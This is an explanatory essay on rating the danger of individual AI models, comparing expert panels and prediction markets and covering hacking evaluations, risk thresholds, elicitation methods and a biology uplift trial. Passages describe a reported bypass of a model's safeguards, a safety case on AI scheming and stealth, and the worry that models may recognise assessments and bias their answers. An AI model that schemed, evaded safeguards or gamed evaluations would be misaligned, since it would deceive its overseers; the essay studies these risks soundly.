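# Markets versus expert panels for rating the danger of individual AI models

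## What is being rated when one AI model is called dangerous?

Before an AI company releases a new model, it decides who may use the model, with which tools and under which safeguards. Together, these choices make up the *deployment*. To make them, the company has to judge how much harm the model could do, because general skills can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that can repair flaws in software can also help someone break into it. A *rating* is a stated judgement of how dangerous one model is in one deployment, ideally the probability of a defined harm within a defined period.

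At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, company staff make this judgement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, subject specialists write up the test results, colleagues comment, and a designated officer decides the final rating, in words such as "low" or "very low". Two other methods could give a number instead.

The first is an expert panel, a chosen group of people whose judgements an organiser collects and combines by a stated procedure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists one such procedure, the Delphi method, among the tools for analysing AI risk. In this method, the organiser gives the panel a series of questionnaires and works towards a consensus. Other organisers take the median of separate estimates. The members may be specialists in virology or computer security, or they may be superforecasters,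 generalists chosen for their record of accurate predictions. A panel can read confidential test results and give reasons for its estimate, but the estimate depends a good deal on how the organiser elicits it.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a defined event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 3 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening expects to gain 2 cents by buying, and one who thinks it has a 1% chance expects to gain 2 cents by selling. Their trades move the price, which observers read as a probability, here 3%. Someone must eventually rule on whether the event happened, a step called *resolution*, so the wording of the contract matters a great deal.

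Neither a market nor an expert panel can answer the question "Is this model dangerous?", because it gives no criteria for deciding the answer. The 2026 release of Anthropic's Mythos models shows how many different questions people can mean by it.

### Capability, hazard and risk

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In hacking, writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is a capability. A criminal gang's use of the model against a hospital network is a hazard. The risk is how likely such an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. It changes with who can access the model, how well hospitals defend themselves and what other tools the gang already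 has.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and declined to make it generally available, giving the model's hacking skills as the main reason. In tests, the model had found and exploited, without human help, flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that they were most concerned by the model's ability to go from single flaws to complete chains of attack. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the defensive programme that received access, which consists of Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software.

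Despite this refusal, Anthropic concluded in the same system card that catastrophic risks "remain low", and added in a footnote that its own safety policy had not required it to hold the model back. The refusal and the low rating are compatible because they concern different harms. The rating covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research. It did not cover criminal use of the model's hacking skills, which was the worry behind the restriction. The word "catastrophic" also has two meanings in the document. Under the company's safety policy it refers to existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems; for regulatory purposes it starts at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage.

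Outside bodies then tested the model's hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would require 20 hours of a human expert's time. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, which matters a great deal in rating the risk.

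Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's claim of a "leap" with the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In the heavily audited code of curl, a widely used data-transfer library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

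So Anthropic was right about a jump in at least one capability, but that isn't yet a danger rating. "Seven months ahead of trend" is not a probability, and the closest Epoch AI came to giving one was to say that wide availability would probably force defenders to patch much faster.

The deployment then changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that on 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, less than three months after it had judged existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic (2026) describes the new release as two configurations of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to selected partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions. The two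 configurations have the same underlying skills but plainly different risks, so a single rating for "the model" would be wrong for at least one of them. Ratings also go out of date when the deployment changes, as it did again when Anthropic allowed all users of the later Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities.

### Two kinds of threshold

A company can tie its decisions to what a model can do or to the harm it expects. A *capability threshold* is a line defined by what a model can do, beyond which the company must add safeguards. A *risk threshold* is a line defined by the likelihood and severity of harm, beyond which the company does not accept a deployment. By the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve developers with published safety policies used capability thresholds. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

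Capability is easier to test than risk, though not easy. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. It also conceded that many existing models already give significant help if a higher threshold, for novel weapons, is read very literally.

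Other industries more often state the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

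A risk estimate can inform a decision about an AI model directly or indirectly. In the direct method, the company estimates the risk of the planned deployment and compares it with a risk threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. In the indirect method, someone sets a risk threshold beforehand and builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm. They use the model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and at release time the company only has to test for the capability.

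Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle, because a capability threshold alone leaves out the likelihood of harm. An alarming capability may do little damage if malicious actors cannot access the model or if society has strengthened its defences. Fixing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to declare the estimated risk acceptable after seeing it. But they regard current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, and they warn that a binding threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In 2024 they advised letting risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, and relying mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

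A panel or a market could either rate a model directly or help to set a capability threshold. A direct rating covers one model with one set of safeguards, and the company needs it in the short time between the last tests and the launch. A rating that helps to set a threshold can cover a hypothetical model, and the raters can spend months on it.

### A question that can be scored

Someone has to specify the harm, its size, the period, the deployment and the comparison before a panel can estimate a model's danger or a market can trade on it. For Fable 5, a question that specifies the first four might be "Within twelve months of the general release of Fable 5 with its June 2026 safeguards, will a single cyberattack cause at least $1 billion in damage?" The dollar figure is the one in Anthropic's regulatory definition. A real contract would also have to specify whose damage estimate counts.

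The answer is a *total risk*, and most of it may have nothing to do with Fable 5, since large cyberattacks happened before the model existed. The *added risk* is the difference that the release makes:

added risk = P(harm if the company releases the model) − P(harm if it does not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such an attack is 6% with the release and 5% without it. The total risk is then 6%, and the release adds one percentage point. If the attackers would use Fable 5 in half of the cases with the release, the chance of an attack involving the model is 3%. Two of those three points come from attackers who would otherwise have succeeded with another tool. A rater could defend 6%, 3% or 1% as "the risk of Fable 5". A risk threshold of 2% would rule out the release if the rater chose 6% or 3%, but allow it at 1%.

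The added risk also depends on which tools people are assumed to have without the model, and companies disagree about that. In the policies that METR quotes, OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's baseline for its biological tests of Mythos Preview was the tools of 2023. Bengio and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

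The last of these comparisons was disputed within days of the June release. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers had reported a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests that supported this claim, including on several weaker models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. This is Anthropic's account. The company argued throughout about added risk, but it reports that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it is hard to know which quantity officials had in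 mind.

That argument has a weakness when many companies use it in turn. If a rule let each release add at most one percentage point of risk over the models already on sale, ten releases that each added 0.9 points would all pass, and the total would rise from 5% to 14%. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, would catch this increase, but it would also count what earlier models had already made possible as part of each new model's danger.

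Whichever baseline is used, nobody can observe both what happens if the company releases the model and what happens if it doesn't. So even if a ruling can settle whether a $1 billion attack happened, it can't settle whether the release raised the chance of one from 5% to 6%.

### How to score the raters

Where events do resolve, three measures of a rater's record are common. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events to which a calibrated rater gives 20%, about a fifth happen. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions, so that lower is better. For probabilities *p* and outcomes *o* on *N* questions,

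Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", compares two randomly chosen cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. It is the chance that a rater gives the first a higher number, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deployments, 5 lead to serious harm. One rater gives every deployment a 0.1% chance of serious harm. A second gives 20% to 20 deployments, 4 of which lead to serious harm, and 0.1% to the other 980, one of which does. A third gives 60% to the same 20 deployments.

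| Rater | Harms the forecasts imply (actual: 5) | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| 20% for the suspect 20, 0.1% for the rest | 5 | 0.0042 | 0.89 |
| 60% for the suspect 20, 0.1% for the rest | 13 | 0.0074 | 0.89 |

The first rater knows nothing about any particular model and understates the average danger fivefold, but gets a Brier score of 0.0050, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The score is low because the rater's squared error is only one in a million on each of the 995 harmless deployments, and the 5 bad misses, at almost 1 apiece, are averaged over all 1,000. Correcting the constant forecast to the true average of 0.5% would improve the score only from 0.004991 to 0.004975. The third rater found four of the five dangerous deployments but scores worse than the rater who found none.

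AUC reveals the first rater's flaw but does not distinguish the second rater from the third, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. The size of the forecasts also matters for a risk threshold, so AUC alone would not be enough to justify trusting a rater's forecast of 0.1%.

Real records are also far shorter than 1,000 deployments. A hundred releases will pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time if the true chance is 0.1% per release, and about 37% of the time if it is 1%. A hundred releases without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence for deciding which of two raters is right when their estimates differ tenfold. Any useful record of a panel's or a market's accuracy has to come from more frequent events, such as benchmark results and smaller incidents.

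## How does an expert panel arrive at a rating?

The simplest way to get a rating from a group of experts is to have them meet and talk until they agree. But the member who talks most tends to sway the rest, even if others know more about the subject, and everyone feels some pressure to compromise. More formal procedures are designed to limit these effects. Suppose a company wants a panel to answer the earlier question about Fable 5 and the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack.

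### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists its basic features as anonymous answers, controlled feedback over several rounds, and a statistical summary as the group's opinion. In the first round, each panellist reads the same evidence and privately writes down an estimate with reasons, so nobody can follow the first speaker. The organiser then circulates the spread of answers and the main arguments without names. Anonymity makes it easier for panellists to change their minds and harder for them to defer to a famous colleague.

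*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it. This is meant to bring out information that only one or two panellists have. For example, a panellist who says 10% when most say 1% may know of a hacking group that the others have never heard of.

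The same rule pushes people towards the middle, since only those at the edges have to justify themselves. Dalkey reported that opinions usually converged strongly over the rounds, but a panel can converge on a wrong answer. Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published. Delphi is also slow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put a typical three-round study at three to four months, longer than Anthropic took to go from withholding Mythos Preview to selling a model of the same class.

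The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private answers but lets the panellists talk. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it in trials of treatments for rare diseases, where data are also scarce. Each panellist first works alone, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that this format reduces their overconfidence.

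An analyst then plots everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator asks the group why the answers differ. Sometimes the panellists simply understood the question differently. One may have counted lost business as damage from a cyberattack, while another counted only ransoms and repairs. After the discussion, each person gives a second estimate in private, so nobody has to agree in public, and the organiser combines these estimates with a formula. Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, and allow two weeks to four months for preparation and then two to six weeks for the questioning.

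Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol on 14 quantities that monitoring programmes later measured at Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperature. They split 76 participants at random into eight groups. The groups' pooled estimates almost always outperformed individuals' estimates, and the discussion round improved both. Hemming and colleagues also cite studies in which years of experience and peers' recommendations did not predict who would judge well, which is a reason to recruit a varied panel instead of a few famous names. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* notes that other researchers have used IDEA to predict which scientific findings will replicate. But nobody has the kind of practice with billion-dollar cyberattacks that reef scientists get from regularly measuring water temperature.

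Cooke's classical model, unlike Delphi and IDEA, requires the organiser to check how well each panellist estimates, by mixing in test questions. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal test question as one whose answer nobody knows yet but which will become known later. The organiser of a panel on Fable 5 could ask how many serious software flaws a public database will record next month. For each quantity, panellists typically give a midpoint and two outer values, and they expect the truth to fall between the outer values 90% of the time.

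The organiser then calculates two scores from the test questions. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the ranges fit the outcomes. On 20 questions, a calibrated panellist should have about 2 answers fall outside their ranges. If 8 do, 4 at each end, a standard statistical test gives a calibrated panellist only about a 0.6% chance of a mismatch that large, so the score is 0.006 out of 1. *Informativeness* rewards narrow ranges, so that panellists can't do well by making every range very wide. A panellist's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone below a cut-off for accuracy gets no weight, as *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* explains.

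This depends on finding good test questions. Jiang and colleagues preferred IDEA partly because such questions are hard to find for rare diseases, and they are even harder to find for AI catastrophes. A panellist who is well calibrated on monthly counts of software flaws may still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

### Combining the answers

Suppose that five experts estimate that a release would add a risk of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and that the company's risk threshold is 2%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 2.88%, which is above the threshold, but the median, or middle estimate, is only 1%. The *geometric mean of odds* also gives 1.0%. To calculate it, the organiser converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

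The rules respond differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 10% to 20% | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.9% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

With the arithmetic mean, one worried expert can block a release almost alone. The answer of 10%, for example, contributes 2 of the rating's 2.88 percentage points. With the geometric mean of odds, one very confident optimist can more than halve the rating. Using the median avoids both problems, but it would also mean ignoring an expert who had good reason to be alarmed.

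The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If exactly one of the five understands the danger correctly, and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean is right, because there is a one in five chance that the true risk is 10%. If all five have read the same evidence and made random errors, as likely to triple the estimate as to divide it by three, the middle of the group is a better guess. A real panel probably has both kinds of disagreement.

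Cooke's weights don't remove the problem. With equal weights for the experts who pass the cut-off, the panel's answer is 0.65% if only those who said 0.3% and 1% pass, and 6.5% if only those who said 3% and 10% pass. An organiser who picks the rule after seeing the answers can more or less pick the rating, so the plan should specify the rule from the start.

### Building a rating from parts

Few people can intuitively judge the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. They may do better with narrower questions, such as how often a criminal gang that has broken into a network manages to take it over. A risk model splits the path to harm into such questions and combines the answers.

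*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues published in 2025. The modellers choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking companies with ransomware, and use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then estimate how an AI model with given benchmark results would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They give their estimates as ranges, and a computer draws thousands of random values from these so that the final figure reflects the experts' uncertainty.

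The main difficulty for a panel is turning a benchmark result into a probability. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz describe, Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. For each task, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the chance that an attacker with that model would succeed in developing malware. The chance without any model was fixed at 25%. Estimates rose with the difficulty of the task, but two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, which is a large gap for just one of the many steps in a full risk model.

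In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt an attack 100 times a year. The attack has four steps, with chances of success of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, so 2% of attempts succeed. One in 50 successful attacks causes at least $1 billion in damage.

P(at least one such attack) = 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9%

Suppose a new AI model raises the chance of success at every step by a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%. The increases at the four steps multiply together, so the share of successful attempts rises to 4.9% and the yearly risk rises by 5.4 percentage points to 9.3%. But if the panel was too pessimistic about every step and the true improvement is only a tenth, the release adds 1.8 points, which is below a threshold of 2 points. Modest errors at each step can therefore decide whether a model passes if they all go in the same direction.

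Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling these connections pair by pair is laborious, since ten parameters form 45 pairs. Jackson and others have proposed a Bayesian network instead, a diagram of causes and effects in which each probability depends on earlier ones. It can represent these connections and defences, but it needs even more estimates from the experts.

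Jackson and colleagues based their review partly on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the risk domain and AI, and that such people are rare. Some thought superforecasters could fill part of the gap, since they can match specialists on certain tasks. It is still unclear whether they can estimate how much an AI model helps with one technical step of a cyberattack.

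The workshop found the data lacking too. Benchmarks measure capability, not risk. Incident reports often leave out whether the attackers used AI, and different sources give very different figures for the damage. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will become harder to observe what they could do without it, so there may be no baseline for measuring the risk AI adds. Most risk models also assume that defenders don't adapt.

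Incomplete coverage is probably the most serious problem with using a risk model to set a threshold. A model of five attack scenarios omits any others, so its total is closer to a lower bound on the risk, but showing that a release is safe requires an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues still see value in building a risk model, even before anyone fills in the numbers, because doing so reveals which assumptions matter. They expect the field to need several models for each risk. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most useful.

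### What expert reviewers rate in practice

Outside experts who review AI companies today mostly judge the quality of an argument or of a company's practices. Their reviews don't usually produce a probability of harm.

Experts come closest to judging a single model when they review a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

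In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers worked on the safety case for about a day a week over three months. Each first read it alone and noted concerns, to avoid groupthink. The team then mapped ways the model could cause harm, looked for counterexamples, weighed the evidence, and built arguments for the opposite conclusion.

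The reviewers found that the safety case did not define "severe harm", so they had to write a definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The safety case also covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers' main counterexamples to the stealth requirement were accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both errors got past ordinary checks without stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike crash is a fair challenge to the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

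The reviewers graded the evidence in five verbal categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". The tests gave moderate confirmation that the model lacked top-level stealth on tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation of this in real use. The results for the model's awareness of its situation were similar. The team considered numerical measures but chose not to report them because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

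An earlier paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), shows how hard it would have been to justify a number. It examines a fragment of a safety case about hacking, with seven parts that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each part needed 99.3% confidence, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubted that anyone could be that confident about uncertain future events. Even this number would be the probability that the argument holds, not the probability of harm, because a model may do no damage even if the argument for its safety fails.

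*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check a company's safety and security claims. It defines four assurance levels for how far readers can rely on an audit, from the first, where auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, to the fourth, where they can rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The audits would cover the whole company, including its information security and internal use of models, because released models are not the only source of risk. Findings would expire when the underlying facts changed. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes narrower tasks for outsiders, such as repeating a company's tests, trying different ones, or checking whether its conclusions follow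 from the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most visible panel rating in AI, but it grades companies rather than individual models. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers, whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, gave letter grades in the domains they knew. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers and averaged them, first within each domain and then across domains. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

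A company can get a good grade even if its models are dangerous. The "risk assessment" grade, for instance, reflects how thoroughly a company tests for dangerous capabilities, and thorough testing may well find some. The company with the best overall grade also withheld Mythos Preview. Readers also can't use a company's grade to distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days before either was released. Reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a wide split.

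Of these methods, only direct elicitation and risk models are designed to produce a probability of harm, and both require a lot of time from experts, who are scarce.

### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz tried to save that time by replacing everyone on a Delphi panel, including the organiser, with language models. Each of five simulated panellists takes a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, reads the evidence, and gives an estimate with reasons. Another instance summarises the answers without saying who gave them, and the panellists revise their estimates.

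Since nobody can observe the true probability of a rare harm, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on quantities with known values. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the estimates of panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when predicting the other agents' mean success rate.

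These are good results, but the test differed somewhat from the intended use. The panels gave only one round of answers, so the test does not show that feedback between rounds helps. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which agents were involved. When the panel saw only anonymous numbers, the correlation was negative on two of the benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest error occurred where the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as would be the case when a company is about to release its most capable model.

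Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one human panel's on average, closer than the two human panels were to each other, while Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points higher than that same panel's. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but less close on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. In the study of sea-level rise, the simulated panels' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half those of the human experts.

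The ransomware study also showed that simulated panels can be corrected and rerun quickly. Most of the simulated panellists had misread a question about the size of ransoms and multiplied the typical payment by the share of victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran the panel again. GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median. A company could likewise rerun a panel whenever it changed a safeguard, which could take weeks with human experts.

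None of these tests shows that a simulated panel can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 3%. An average error of 5 percentage points may be acceptable for a success rate of 40%, but it is larger than the 2% threshold in the earlier example. The panellists also understated their uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Five roles played by one language model are also less diverse than five people. In the ransomware study, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task before feedback and only 0.5 after it. The same role on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. An organiser who ran the panel on a single model would see near-agreement and could mistake it for confidence. Using models from several developers would reveal more of the real disagreement. Jackson and colleagues also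 worry that the panellists have the same basic design as the systems they assess, and that more capable models may recognise an assessment and bias their answers. Using several developers' models might also help with this.

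## How accurate have expert panels been about AI?

Experts and superforecasters have predicted how well AI models would do on tests and how much the models would help people in a laboratory, and the outcomes of many of those predictions are now known. However, nobody can check a panel's estimate of the danger that one release adds.

### A trial in the laboratory

The closest thing to a test of a danger rating is a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work in biology. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from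 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no written protocols. The only teaching they received was safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. The main measure was the share of each group that finished all three core tasks.

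Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
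| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters therefore overestimated the beginners, and did so by more when the beginners had AI models. The trial's designers had been even further off, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they calculated how many participants they needed.

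The forecast for the group with models was clearly wrong. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have finished, and 4 or fewer would finish in roughly one in a million such trials. The error for the internet-only group could be partly luck. With a true rate of 12%, 5 or fewer successes would happen about 9% of the time.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the *ratio* between the groups' success rates, which is closer to what a danger rating needs. The median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3. The observed ratio was 0.79, but so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' figure. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

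Other measures in the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and that group had more people complete the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result was not statistically significant, but that does not mean the models had no effect.

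The ranking of the three groups is also less certain than it looks in the table. Parry and colleagues call the differences between groups somewhat noisy, and none of their comparisons was statistically significant by the usual standard. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order held in more than 75% of the samples. They suggest that forecasting skill may matter more than field knowledge for this kind of question, but decline to conclude much from one result.

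The virologists seem to have erred mainly by overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They thought that nearly a third would succeed with the internet alone, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. Their medians imply that models would add 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. If the question had been about *added* risk, the two groups would have given similar answers, and both would have been too high.

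### Would newer models help more?

A panel in late 2026 would be rating much better models than those in the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In the DNA task, only 29 of the 77 people with access to models had a workable plan for their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. Participants were therefore held back by bad advice as well as poor lab technique, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect. In November 2026 they still described such trials as yet to be done.

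According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. But writing a workable protocol is easier than carrying it out, and the laboratory finding doesn't show how many novices would have failed without a model.

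The forecasters expected little change. After learning the trial's result, they gave a median forecast of 7% for the group with models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% for 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters may well have overcorrected, because that range is very narrow for people whose previous median was five times too high, and it leaves little room for the improvements that Rodriguez and colleagues describe.

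Trials can correct a panel's beliefs, but slowly. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use for each release. Even then, a panel rating a new model would have to extrapolate from a trial of an older one.

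### Forecasts of AI progress

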